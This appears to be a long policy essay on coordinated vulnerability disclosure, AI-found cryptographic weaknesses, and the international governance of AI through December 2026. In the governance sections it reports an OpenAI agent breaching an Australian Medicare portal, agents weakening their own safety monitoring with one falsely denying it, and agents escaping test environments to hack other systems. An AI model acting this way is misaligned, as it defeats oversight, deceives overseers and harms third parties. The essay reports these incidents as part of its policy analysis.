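Coordinated disclosure works best when skilled people find a few flaws at a time. By early 2026, AI could find them much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it repaired in 2025.

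In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers discover them. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes a running count, which makes this part of the work easier to follow. The first column of figures comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the second from Anthropic's November update (2026).

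| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

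Most of the possible flaws the models have found haven't reached the maintainers. By November the models had found 37,966. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step in getting flaws to maintainers, and it now sends many reports without an independent check.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. It counted only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 of those had appeared since September, while total findings had grown by almost 12,000. The ledger shows a flaw's details only after a disclosure period ends, which probably explains why its count is lower than the dashboard's 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that the public figures omit flaws that partners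 such as Microsoft and Cisco repair quietly in their own products. But even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck's other evidence suggests that the backlog is less dangerous than its size implies. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rated six of 34 published reports as low severity and rejected another 19, which still took time to read.

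Reporting flaws faster wouldn't help if maintainers can't keep up. According to an account on longform.social of Anthropic's May update, some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them more time to design repairs. But waiting is also risky, since attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws. In August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports.

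A maintainer's fix protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. Glasswing therefore has the same problem as Kaminsky's fix, but across hundreds of projects.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of encryption on the web. NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards for them in August 2024.

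In October 2026 NIST set a timetable for dropping the old cryptographic methods. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it would discourage their use after 2030. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), its standards would forbid them after 2035. By Mosca's inequality, this timetable was already too late for some data that must stay secret for many years. The timetable also assumed that the main threat would come from quantum computers.

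AI had meanwhile become good at finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described new attacks on a proposed signature method and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The company could explain the attacks openly because they didn't affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to acquire this skill, since organisations were already changing their encryption. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the mathematical problems that encryption relies on.

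On 2 December the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of further discoveries, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to the new standards, and eight large technology companies supported the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

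Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. The companies didn't name the weak methods or explain how or exactly when the researchers found them. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

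Secrecy gives defenders a head start. If the companies named the weak method, other researchers would know where to look, and some of them might work for hostile governments or criminals. Nobody knows how long the head start will last, but two companies made such discoveries within the same few months, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same.

But the people who have to replace the encryption don't know what is wrong with it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who know the details have, as he understands it, promised to keep quiet, so everyone else has to guess. Several well-informed people guessed differently:

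- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.
- He then told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, considers a retreat. Shostack adds that the guidelines "are not very clear".
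- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the NSA's wording that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be safe for a while.
- Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change it quickly, as Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports.

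If Valsorda is right, a company could switch to RSA for now and take more care over the permanent replacement, but if Prince's first warning is right, that would waste time. NIST's statement of 3 December didn't settle the question. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST expressed confidence in the new standards and urged organisations to move faster, but didn't name any weak method.

Soghoian fears that organisations will break important systems by rushing. Intel's withdrawn repair in 2018 shows that even a product's maker can do this.

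The companies faced the dilemma that Bostrom illustrates with Szilard, who couldn't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without revealing the dangerous information. Their problem was easier to solve, because people can adopt the new encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old one. A short warning from a source they trust may be enough. Persuading a parliament to accept foreign inspectors would be much harder without saying what the inspectors were looking for.

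The response also relied on work that was already complete. If the companies had made the same discoveries in 2016, they would have had no new standards to move to. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so even now the change will come too late for some secrets.

### Why repairs are easier than restraint

The table compares the cases. Its day counts start from when somebody raised the danger with people who could act on it or, for Glasswing, from the project's launch.

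| Case | Who acted first | Who bore the cost | Days to first action | Days to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 11 scientists, then about 140 at Asilomar | Researchers who postponed experiments | About 400, to the call for a halt | About 1,100, to NIH's rules |
| H5N1 | 39 flu researchers | The same researchers | About 130, to the pause | Not reached; work resumed after a year |
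| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists | The few researchers working towards them | At least one stopped before the warning | Not reached; no binding rules from the steps described here |
| Domain name flaw | 16 engineers, then many suppliers | Suppliers and server administrators | 99, to the joint release | Not reached when a quarter of servers lacked the repair that autumn |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Three chip designers and large software companies | Those companies, and users with slower computers | 216, to the announcement; some repairs came earlier | Years for Spectre, which needed new chips |
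| Glasswing, open-source part | Anthropic and maintainers of 680 projects | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | Under 45; 97 repairs by then | Not reached; 4,458 reported flaws left after 209 days |
| Encryption findings | Two AI companies and the US government | Everyone who must replace encryption | Unknown; discovery dates are secret | Mid-2027 for the two companies; up to 2035 under NIST's October timetable, which it is revising |

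When suppliers released the Kaminsky repair, operators still had to install it, just as countries still have to carry out a treaty after signing it. Counting only the time up to the release therefore makes the repair look much faster than a treaty.

The first steps were still faster than most treaties, partly because few people had to agree. The 16 engineers at Microsoft could understand the flaw, and their companies could change their own products without asking a parliament. Kaminsky didn't have to spend months persuading the public that the danger was real. In the biology cases, the people who best understood the risk were often running the experiments, so they could reduce it immediately by stopping.

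A company also usually benefits from repairing its own product, whatever its rivals do. If a repair costs the company 1 unit and saves its customers, and therefore the company, 4, the company gains 3 even if no rival makes the same repair. Companies still have to coordinate the release date so that one company's repair doesn't expose the others' customers.

Restraint is different. Suppose two laboratories are considering a risky experiment. If only one does it, that laboratory gains 3 in prestige, and if both do it, each gains 1.5. Each experiment also creates an expected loss of 1 for each laboratory, on top of the risk to everyone else.

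| | The other laboratory stops | The other laboratory continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −1 |
| Continue | 2 | −0.5 |

The figures show what one laboratory gains or loses. It does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would prefer stopping together to continuing together. A company can repair its own software without having to trust a rival, but a laboratory that stops has to trust its rival to stop too.

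Biologists managed to stop anyway, partly because they needed only a temporary halt and the relevant groups were small. Funders and journals could also have penalized anyone who carried on. Continuing in secret would have gained academic scientists little, because they get little credit for an experiment until they publish it, and publishing reveals that they did it.

None of that restrains anyone who benefits from working in secret. The Soviet weapons programme didn't need to publish, and a company can profit from a discovery without publishing its methods. The AI companies that have proposed slowing development together would face this problem with far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues had in 1974.

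## The international response to AI since 2023

The leaders of the biggest AI companies warned in 2023 that their technology could threaten human survival, and in 2026 several of them backed a call to slow it down. Governments have been meeting about the danger throughout that time. They haven't finished responding, so nobody knows whether they will be in time, but we can compare each step they have taken with the evidence available when they took it.

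The timeline sorts the responses into four types:

- talk: meetings, or a decision to hold them;
- text: published wording that doesn't yet bind anybody;
- binding duty: a rule that somebody must obey by law;
- working measure: something people are already doing that reduces the danger.

| Date | Warning or evidence | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | | |
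| May 2023 | Company heads and researchers warn of extinction | | |
| November 2023 | | Bletchley summit: 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration | Text |
| November 2023 | | Britain sets up an institute to test advanced models | Working measure, but voluntary |
| May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | Seoul summit: 16 companies make safety promises | Text |
| September 2024 | | Council of Europe opens a convention for signature | Text |
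| September 2024 | | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | Text |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Text |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | | |
| February 2025 | | Paris summit: the United States and Britain refuse to sign | Text |
| August 2025 | | UN sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Talk |
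| September 2025 | 200 public figures call for "red lines" by the end of 2026 | | |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | India summit | Text |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | | |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask for tools to slow development | First Global Dialogue meets | Talk |
| August 2026 | | European Commission gains power to inspect models and fine companies | Binding duty |
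| September 2026 | Australia's government learns of the June breach; Anthropic's head calls for a slowdown | United States and China agree on regular talks and an incident channel | Text |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents reach 19 | | |
| November 2026 | METR reports that task length doubles every 3.6 months | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in major military actions | Talk |
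| November 2026 | | Arms conference agrees to start developing rules on autonomous weapons | Talk |

Twelve of the 14 responses are discussions or documents. Of the other two, one is a law the EU began writing before the 2023 warnings, and the other depends on companies letting a government institute test their models.

### From predictions to incidents

The warnings of 2023 were predictions. In March, thousands of people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asking companies to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months, but the leading companies carried on. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

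Governments then asked for a shared account of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led about 100 experts in writing the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The experts disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were.

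In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June. Four days later, the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence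 but had no satisfying explanation.

A government can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. Australia could do nothing about the Medicare breach for about three months because it didn't know about it. Some American states now require companies to report serious AI incidents, and New York's law gives them about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website. These reports go to state officials, so a foreign government might still not hear about an incident.

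### What 13 doublings would mean

On 20 November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR gives models tasks, most of them in software, and times how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. METR found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

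In March 2025 the time horizon of the best models was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. That is almost five doublings in 20 months, or one every little over four months. Because the two sets of tasks differ, this is only a rough check on METR's figure.

If the pace held, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to some of the response times in earlier cases and to Guest's four-year estimate for an agreement between the United States and China.

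| How long a response takes | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth if each doubling took twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months, like the treaties after Chernobyl | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 28 months, like the Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole | 7.8 | 220 times | 15 times |
| 48 months, Guest's estimate | 13.3 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Thirteen doublings from 27 hours would be more than a century of full-time work for one person, and nobody could test a model on a task that long. A model's danger also doesn't increase in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

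The arithmetic does show that a treaty's terms could quickly go out of date. Negotiators have to specify which models an agreement covers, and several governments do this by the amount of computation used in training. GCSP reports that South Korea and China both refer to roughly 10²⁶ operations, and it suggests an international threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The article adds that governments would have to review the threshold because improved algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation. Even with a review every two years, almost seven doublings could occur between reviews.

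### Summits, a convention and the UN

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

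The later summits moved away from safety, and the name changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain didn't. The New Delhi meeting in February 2026 concentrated on access to AI and its economic benefits. None of the four declarations provides for inspections or penalties.

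The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has gone further and written a treaty. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force. But the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and lets each country choose how to apply its principles to private companies, so ratifying it wouldn't oblige anybody to stop training a dangerous model.

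The UN's work includes more countries but has even less force. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces it from an advisory body in 2023 to the Global Digital Compact, in which all 193 members promised to cooperate more on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue to discuss it. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and the panel presented its first report. According to the United Nations, the resolution that created the panel also provides for its co-chairs to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

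Members can't easily give these bodies more power soon. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the only chance to review both comes in 2027 or 2028. Any country can propose a resolution before then, but Oweke thinks a bigger role for the UN depends on persuading the United States, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". He also complains that AI companies ask governments to act together but don't take part seriously when the UN discusses AI.

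Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow development lies with a few companies and their home governments. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN focus on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. That approach would have fit the Medicare case, where the company and the harm were in different countries.

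A group of outsiders called on governments to agree by a deadline on international "red lines", or bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call on 22 September 2025. It suggested several bans, including on the design of biological weapons and on mass surveillance, but left the exact bans open, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. Mezha's *Experts urge world governments to define "red lines"* names former presidents of Ireland and Colombia among more than 200 early signatories. The campaign's own page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, now lists more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations.

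The signatories wanted governments to agree on the red lines and have enforcement working by the end of 2026. That gave governments 15 months to choose the bans, negotiate them and put them into effect. The Montreal Protocol, which covered only a few chemicals, took 28 months just to be adopted. By early December governments had reached no such agreement. On 19 November President Trump had told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

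### The European law

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of governments binding companies across borders. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

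That took just over three years from the company heads' warning in May 2023. It would probably have taken longer without the earlier draft. The Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so the EU could create these duties without waiting for the US or China to agree.

The incidents with AI agents are the first serious test of these powers. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so it doesn't cover such tests, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they're right, the law would apply to models on sale but not to some of the experiments that could go wrong before a model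 goes on sale.

Enforcement also costs money. Chatham House puts the EU's budget for enforcing and implementing the AI Act at €1 billion, and cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will invest $527 billion in 2026. Regulators can inspect a model without spending that much, but they need staff who understand it, and companies can pay those people more.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

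Governments have spent much longer discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. The talks take place in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and the parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at a U.N. conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but the countries did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

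If the experts finish on time, the text will be ready in late 2028, 15 years after the talks began. Countries that want binding rules would then have to persuade those that don't, and any agreement would still need to be ratified.

Lack of warning can't explain this delay, because governments took up the subject before fully autonomous weapons were in wide use, the early start that Bostrom recommends. But the countries with the most advanced armed forces had the most to lose from a ban, and 13 years of talks didn't change that. More time helps only if somebody uses it to change what the reluctant countries gain or lose, as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures and fund did.

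### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement between them could do more to limit AI than any of the broader international texts. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then said little jointly about AI until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue after the visit but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS wrote *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

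The US and China began a dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments published almost matching statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments said they would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

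In RAND's exercises, players facing an AI crisis wished that such a channel already existed, so the September agreement is useful preparation. But the governments left out details the channel needs to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by 17 November officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

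The nuclear hotline of 1963 began operating 71 days after the agreement to create it was signed. The AI channel was 71 days old on 5 December 2026. Agreeing on what the two offices should report is harder than connecting them, because an early warning might reveal how advanced a country's secret models are. An American official who learned that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory would have to decide within hours whether to tell Beijing.

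Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described wider aims on 10 November. He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the article also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

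Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

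Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. This could matter more than the nuclear promise of 2024 because it also covers conventional weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the agreement first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. Under the narrower version, a swarm of drones could choose its own targets as long as a general had ordered the attack. Bessent did not define involvement or say how either side could check the other's compliance.

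Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. This may also allow more time, since a pause in Gan's model lasts longer when the follower has less computing power. But the restrictions give China another reason to distrust American proposals, and they speed up its efforts to make its own chips.

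The two governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. In September China's foreign ministry said it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global regulation, so for now the bilateral talks are the only channel both governments accept for limiting the risks of the most advanced models.

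Much depends on the two leaders personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the two countries began negotiations on limiting AI now and needed four years, his successor would have to finish them. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the September meeting's emphasis on officials, military contacts and crisis management could make the improvement in relations more durable (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

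The leaders plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce, which they have extended only to 10 January 2027, is likely to take up much of the meeting.

### Companies that offer to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

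In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but didn't help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker. Rivals can endorse a slowdown without committing to anything until someone proposes one with dates and inspectors.

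Amodei became more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed American legislation that would require:

- risk assessments and outside testing for the most advanced models;
- independent evaluators inside the companies;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

The government could also block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

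David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new company can. But the same rules would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and the objection doesn't show whether the danger is real.

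On 30 November Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. It had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into stronger AI.

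In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay. If the ratio held for longer delays, which it might not, the company would have to delay training for well over a year to postpone those capabilities by a month.

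The small effect isn't surprising, because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments in the meantime and other companies can keep training. The forecast of three days measures only how much later the danger arrives. The delay could be worth more if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security problem.

A delay observed by every leading company would provide more time, but each company would have to trust the others not to continue in secret. The laboratories weighing a risky experiment had the same problem. Amodei's plan addresses it within the United States by having the government check that companies comply. The US government can't check companies in China, which is partly why the employees asked for an international effort.

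### Too slow, early or unnecessary

Chatham House is among those who think governments are too slow. It argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its own companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its secret models. Other countries hesitate because they depend on one of the two for technology. Chatham House suggests that a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination.

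China's objection resembles the Soviet one to the Baruch Plan, and the results since 2023 mostly support pessimism about international cooperation. Chatham House describes global discussions as at a standstill and the US government as preferring no regulation at all, but the United States and China have since started a dialogue. The US government also used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let the company restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government can therefore act quickly against a company at home, though it may not want to share that power.

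A more hopeful view is that the response is on the right track but at an early stage. GCSP finds that very different governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. They are also converging on similar remedies. In June Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Shanghai AI Lab in China and the company G42 in the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for testing their own models. GCSP argues that countries also began with narrow, practical steps in aviation and nuclear safety, and later built on them.

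The ozone agreements followed this pattern, but when governments adopted the weaker Vienna Convention, they also set a target date for the Montreal Protocol. The September statements by the United States and China gave a date for the next meeting but no deadline for a result. Similar national rules also don't stop a race, since each country can relax its own whenever it fears falling behind.

Others think strong international measures aren't needed yet because the danger is in dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, like electricity, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse than restrict who can build powerful models. Bessent also favours holding back, but because he sees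 America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

METR's results count against any assumption that the models will improve slowly, but they don't refute an argument about how quickly people will use them. The known incidents have also done limited harm. However, an agent can break into a government portal before society adopts it, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the incidents of 2026.

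Even opponents of a treaty could want governments to hear about incidents promptly, since a record of what AI agents have done would help show whether they or the treaty's supporters are right. For now, much of that record becomes public only when a company decides to publish it.

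## Arrangements made before a danger is visible

Governments can do some of the work on an agreement before they know which danger it will address. They can settle on a quick way to change a treaty, draft a text, or pay engineers to develop inspection equipment. Each shortens a different part of the response time, and the legal parts have been easier to shorten than the technical ones.

### Legal shortcuts

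| Technique | Case | Time it took | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with later protocols | Sulphur protocol to the 1979 air pollution convention | 5 years 8 months after the convention | Explaining the danger and starting talks |
| Adjustment without ratification | Faster CFC cuts, agreed in 1990 | 8 months from adoption to taking effect | Ratification |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship safety rules of May 2018 | 19 months from adoption to taking effect | Ratification |
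| Provisional application | Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | Immediate, instead of 30 days | The wait for entry into force |
| Binding Security Council decision | Resolution 1373 | 17 days after the attacks of September 2001 | Negotiation and ratification |

A framework convention sets a general goal and creates a forum where members can later add protocols with specific duties. European and North American governments signed one on air pollution in November 1979 that set no limits on emissions. In July 1985 a group of them signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. By then the governments had a shared monitoring network and no longer had to argue about whether pollution crossed borders. They still disagreed about the cuts, and Britain, the United States and Poland did not join the protocol.

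A convention can become a substitute for action if nobody sets a date for the next step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that two legal scholars advise listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. The Vienna Convention's negotiators did something similar for ozone.

A treaty can allow its members to tighten its rules later without ratifying it again. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol sped up the cuts in chemicals that the protocol already covered. This change, called an adjustment, bound every member from March 1991. They also added new chemicals by amendment, which took effect about 17 months later, in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. Governments can use adjustments only for the kinds of change they agreed to allow when they joined.

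The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, uses tacit acceptance to amend treaties, which means that a government's silence counts as consent. It introduced this method because waiting for a set share of members to accept each amendment had caused long delays. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, governments have two years to object to most technical amendments, or as little as one year if two-thirds of those voting choose a shorter period. An amendment fails only if objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping, according to the legal database i-law.

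The amendments of May 2018 took effect in January 2020, according to i-law. Changes to the IMO's own founding treaty need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of its members. One set, adopted in November 1993, took nine years to enter into force, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, and i-law lists another, from December 2021, as not yet in force. The two treaties deal with different matters, so the procedure may not explain all of the difference in timing. Even tacit acceptance takes about a year and a half, because the rules take effect six months after the period for objections ends.

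Provisional application means a state starts following a treaty before it is legally in force. On 21 August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. On 14 September, under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it immediately instead of waiting 30 days for it to enter into force. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, and within a month Syria had made its declared production equipment unusable.

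Most of that speed came from an existing organisation with trained inspectors. The legal promise saved at most a few weeks. The inspectors could destroy only what Syria declared or what they could find themselves, and international investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017.

### Seventeen days

The UN Security Council has the fastest procedure, because its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state without ratification. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council met at 10.50 p.m., unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, and adjourned three minutes later. The resolution required every state to make funding terrorism a crime and freeze terrorists' assets, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

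After the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council imposed on all states some of the main duties in the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. Diplomats had already worked out those duties, but only four states had ratified the convention before the attacks, and it was not yet in force.

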